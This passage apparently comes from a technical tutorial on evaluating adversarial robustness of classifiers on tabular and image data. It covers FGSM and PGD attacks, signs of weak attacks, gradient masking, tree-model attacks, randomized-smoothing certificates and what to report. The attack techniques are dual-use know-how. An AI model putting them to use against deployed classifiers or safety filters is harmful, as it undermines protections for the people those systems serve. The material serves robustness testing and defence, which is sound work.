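| Phishing | 94.6%, 0% | 96.8%, 0% | 98.0%, 80.6% |
| German (credit) | 98.7%, 21.7% | 89.5%, 70.4% | 9.4%, 9.4% |
| Electricity (prices) | 59.6%, 59.6% | 62.6%, 62.6% | 80.2%, 77.8% |
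| Pendigits (handwriting) | 77.0%, 77.0% | 85.4%, 85.0% | 90.8%, 85.8% |
| Covertype (forests) | 92.4%, 0% | 95.0%, 0% | 88.7%, 56.7% |

Every record altered by sign steps was an outlier on Phishing and Covertype, but none was on Electricity. Sign steps can therefore produce plausible records on some datasets, and a tester has to measure this for each dataset.

The latent-space attack depends on how well the autoencoder rebuilds records. The German dataset has only 1,000 records, and the autoencoder reproduced 74% of the categories correctly. A rebuilt record therefore has, on average, about three of its 11 categories wrong before the attack changes anything. The latent-space attack succeeded on 9.4% of the records, while FGSM succeeded on 98.7%, so the latent-space attack's failures are weak evidence about the model.

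The comparison also favours the latent-space attack, because the autoencoder that generates its records is also used to decide which records are outliers. The outlier test appears too lenient, because as printed it compares a distance with a threshold meant for the squared distance. When records are compressed to 16 numbers, this makes the limit 26.3 instead of 5.1.

Multiplying the success rate by the share of records that are not outliers gives the true share of in-distribution successes only if success and outlier status are independent. Suppose half the records fool the model and half are outliers. The formula gives 25%, but the true share could be anything from 0% to 50%. Testers can avoid this by counting the records that fool the model and are not outliers. They should check validity separately, because a record can look typical and still break a rule that links two fields.

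### Signs of a weak attack

If few valid records fool the model, the model may be robust or the attack may be weak. Several signs point to a weak attack.

| Sign | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| The gradient is zero for many inputs | A saturated loss, or a step without a derivative | Use the gradient of the score, or replace the step |
| Random flips do as well as scored ones | Flip scores that say little about real effects | Run the model on a shortlist of flips |
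| Success is still rising at the last step | The search stopped too early | Take more or larger steps |
| One step does better than many | Poor step size, or unreliable gradients | Tune the step size and add random starts |
| The attack fails even without a budget | A flat region, or an error in the code | Change the loss |
| Exhaustive search finds errors that the attack missed | Flips that work only together | Test pairs, or use beam search |

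A comparison with random flips is fair only if both methods have the same flip budget, permitted flips and number of model runs. The comparison matters because, on the political blogs graph, random edges did slightly more damage than edges chosen by gradient.

For the exhaustive check, the tester can temporarily limit the attack to 12 binary features, which have 4,096 combinations. If trying every combination finds errors for 40 of 100 records and the attack finds errors for only 30, the attack misses a quarter of the vulnerable records. It will probably miss more when it can change all the features.

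He and colleagues' results show one of these signs. On the Adult data, they also attacked a soft decision tree, which replaces each yes-or-no split with a probability. FGSM succeeded on 92.0% of the records, but PGD succeeded on only 81.8%. PGD took ten steps, each a tenth of the radius, so a feature could reach its limit only if its gradient never changed sign. Longer steps would have been a sensible next test.

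*Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) turns several signs of a failed attack into automatic checks. One check marks an attack as unfinished if the best loss changed over the last ten steps by at least 1% of the total improvement. Another finds successful inputs that the software discarded. The versions of PGD in four widely used toolboxes, including Foolbox, returned the last input of the search even if only an earlier one had fooled the model. Saving the best valid input from the whole search avoids this error.

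Pintor and colleagues also run the attack without a budget. Some input must then belong to another class, so an attack that finds none is faulty. For tabular data, the tester also has to let the fixed features change. If only the guarantor could change, for example, the loan applicant would still be rejected, and even a working attack would fail.

### Gradient masking

Gradient masking occurs when a model's gradients do not point towards nearby adversarial examples. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) describes it as one of the most common reasons a defence seems to work and later fails.

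The computed gradient of the loss can become zero without any change in the model's decisions. Suppose someone multiplies the loan model's score by 100. The applicant's score becomes 70, and the probability of rejection rounds to exactly 1 in ordinary computer arithmetic. Software that calculates the gradient from the difference between this probability and 1 gets zero, so a sign step does nothing and every flip score is zero. The applicant is still as easy to misclassify as before. Using the gradient of the score instead of the loss solves the problem.

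*Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) distinguishes shattered gradients, which are missing or wrong, from stochastic gradients, which depend on randomness when the model runs. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) notes that some models have shattered gradients because they round their internal numbers to save memory, and the derivative of rounding is zero almost everywhere.

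*Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* contains a clear case of masking. One of its models, a Laplacian random-feature classifier, recognised 89.4% of unaltered images of handwritten Japanese characters. At a budget of 8 pixel levels, its accuracy was 84.6% under PGD but 30.1% under SPSA, which estimates slopes by running the model at randomly shifted inputs. A gradient attack normally lowers accuracy more than a gradient-free one, so the PGD figure greatly overstates this model's robustness. PGD was the stronger attack on a similar classifier with a Gaussian kernel, tested on clothing images, where accuracy was 42.9% under PGD and 49.2% under SPSA.

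A tester can check whether the software computes the gradient correctly by measuring the slope directly. For a random direction v of length 1 and a small distance η, the two quantities

v·g and (L(x + ηv) − L(x − ηv)) / (2η)

should nearly agree. *DRIFT* (2025), which proposes a defence for image models, used ten directions per image and three distances. It reported differences of about 0.001 to 0.01 and concluded that its gradients were informative.

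Those differences may be less reassuring than they look. The median gradient length was 1.67, and a 224 by 224 pixel colour image has 150,528 inputs, so the slope in a random direction would typically be about 1.67/√150,528, or 0.004. If the reported differences are absolute, they are as large as the slopes. The tester should divide the difference by the size of the slope.

Plotting the loss over a wider area can reveal problems that this check misses. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* plotted it along two directions, one towards a known adversarial example and the other at right angles to the first. The surface was full of spikes, so ordinary gradient steps were unlikely to succeed.

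*When Normalization Selects the Sign* (2026), a study of quantum attention models, makes its robustness claims depend on four checks:

- PGD with a very large budget must fool the model.
- SPSA must not reach a higher loss than PGD.
- The loss must not fall as the budget grows.
- PGD must reach a higher loss than a random permitted perturbation.

All 50 model runs passed, but the study checked only one example per run. The third check could not fail, because the study carried the best perturbation from each budget forward to the next. Without this step, the loss fell at some point in 5 of 40 distinct cases. Carrying perturbations forward is good practice, but the results without it are a more useful check on the search.

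Passing such checks does not rule out masking. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) uses a counterexample to show that five typical signs of masking, commonly treated as a conclusive test, are not conclusive. Pintor and colleagues also warn that a stronger attack may succeed even when none of their indicators detects a problem.

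### Models without a usable gradient

If a single step in the model, such as rounding, lacks a derivative, the tester can keep that step when running the model but treat its derivative as 1 when computing the gradient. If the model adds random noise, the tester can average the gradient over many runs to get a steadier direction.

For a decision tree, the tester can attack a surrogate. If the attack fails, the tester can use Pintor and colleagues' check to look for altered inputs that fool the surrogate but not the tree. Many such inputs suggest that the surrogate caused the failure, and the tester needs one that matches the tree more closely.

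Attacks that only run the model don't need a surrogate. *Boundary on the Table* proposes one for mixed tabular data that uses only the model's decisions, and notes that HopSkipJump needs careful changes to keep categories valid. Some gradient-free attacks don't suit trees. In Silva and colleagues' test, ZOO, which estimates slopes from small changes to the input, changed none of the 1,000 predictions, probably because the small changes crossed no threshold and so every estimated slope was zero.

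For a small tree model, the tester can also run one value from each interval between thresholds, because the output is constant within an interval. Suppose a tree-based loan model has 20 thresholds for the debt ratio and 20 for income within the permitted radii. Each feature then has 21 intervals, which makes 441 combinations. With 12 combinations of discrete features, the full test takes 5,292 model runs. If the decision is the same in every run, the tester has proved that no permitted perturbation can change it.

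### What a certificate adds

When an attack fails, some untested input might still have worked. A certificate rules this out, because it is a proof that no change within the budget alters the model's answer. For the linear loan model, adding up the largest possible gains gave such a proof, but a neural network usually needs a different method.

A gradient-based estimate does not certify that a model is robust. The CLEVER score, for instance, is meant to estimate the smallest perturbation that could fool a model, but *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018) shows that masked gradients can make it too high.

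To produce certificates, randomized smoothing replaces the model with a smoothed version that runs the original on many noisy copies of the input and uses the share of copies that receive each answer. A small change to the input makes some noisy copies more likely and others less likely, and the size of this shift limits how much the shares can change.

*Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) extends this to inputs with both kinds of feature. The method adds Gaussian noise to the continuous features and randomly replaces discrete values. The certificate covers every combination of up to d flips and a continuous change of L2 length up to ε.

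Separate certificates for continuous changes and for flips would not guarantee robustness to both together, because each holds only if the other kind of feature keeps its original values. The prediction for the loan applicant stayed the same under a sign step or a flip alone, but changed when the two were combined.

The same effect occurs in randomized smoothing. Suppose an input has one continuous and one binary feature. The noise has a standard deviation of 1 for the continuous feature and flips the binary feature with probability 0.2. The model answers correctly on 95% of the noisy copies, and the certificate requires it to be correct on more than 50% after the attack.

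- If the attacker moves the continuous feature by 1.2, the share of correct answers is at least Φ(1.645 − 1.2), or 67%, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.
- If the attacker flips the binary feature, copies with the flipped value become four times as common, rising from 20% to 80%. In the worst case all the errors are among them, so the error rate rises from 5% to 20%, leaving 80% correct.
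- If the attacker does both, the share of correct answers may fall to 44%.

Both separate certificates hold, but the joint one fails. To find the worst case, Delattre and colleagues use the likelihood ratio γ, which measures how much more common a noisy copy becomes after the attack. The noise is independent for the two kinds of feature, so

log γ = log γ₁ + log γ₂,

with one term for the discrete part and one for the continuous part. The worst possible model makes its errors on the copies with the highest total. A copy can have a high total because of either part or both, so separate limits on γ₁ and γ₂ cannot describe this set.

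Let p be the original share of correct answers, σ the standard deviation of the noise and r the length of the continuous change. The worst model is correct on copies whose γ is at most t, where t is the solution of

Σ p₁(z | x₁)·Φ(A(z)) = p, with A(z) = (r²/2 + σ²(log t − log γ₁(z))) / (σr).

Here p₁(z | x₁) is the probability that noise turns the discrete part x₁ into z. If the attacker changes x₁ to x₁′, the guaranteed share is

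Σ p₁(z | x₁′)·Φ(A(z) − r/σ).

The certificate uses r = ε and takes the lowest result over all permitted sets of flips.

Delattre and colleagues tested the method on the Adult dataset with a linear support vector machine. They could certify more than 30% of the records up to a continuous radius of 1.9, measured on standardised features, when no flips were allowed, but none beyond 0.75 when two flips were allowed. A certificate for the continuous features alone would therefore have greatly overstated how well the model withstands simultaneous changes to continuous and discrete features.

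They describe this experiment as a sanity check. A linear model also has an exact certificate that needs no noise, like the one for the loan model. Comparing the smoothed certificate with the exact one would have shown how conservative the smoothed one is.

The guarantee applies to the smoothed model, which may be less accurate than the original. It also relies on random samples, so there is a 1% risk of overestimating the original share of correct answers. Because the guarantee covers every change within the budget, including those that produce invalid records, it may fail to certify a record that no valid attack could break.

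Running the model on so many noisy copies is slow. For a safety filter that reads text and images, the joint certificate took about 500 seconds per input with 10,000 copies, compared with 156 seconds for images alone.

### What to report

A reader can interpret a success rate only if the report also states:

- **Both budgets:** the radius of each continuous feature, in its own units, and the maximum number of flips.
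- **Fixed features:** every feature the attack could not change, along with the rules that link the others.
- **Success after repair:** the share of correctly classified records for which the attack found a valid record that fools the model.
- **Flips used:** how many flips the successful attacks made, since an attack that needs one is more worrying than an attack that needs five.
- **Compute:** the number of model runs, gradient computations and random starts per record, and the running time.

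If the tester used several attacks, a record counts as broken when any of them succeeds, as with random starts. Silva and colleagues' tool rates robustness from 0 to 100. Their intrusion detector scored 65 when they averaged over the constrained attacks and A2PM, but only 13 when they used just the most effective ones. The average score was 83 with the unconstrained attacks, because the tool discounted nearly all of their successes as unrealistic.

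For the loan applicant, the report would give radii of 0.1 for the scaled debt ratio and income and a budget of one flip, and it would list the past default and category as held fixed. It would state that the sign step and the added guarantor together reversed the decision, and that this took one gradient computation and one run of the model on the altered record.
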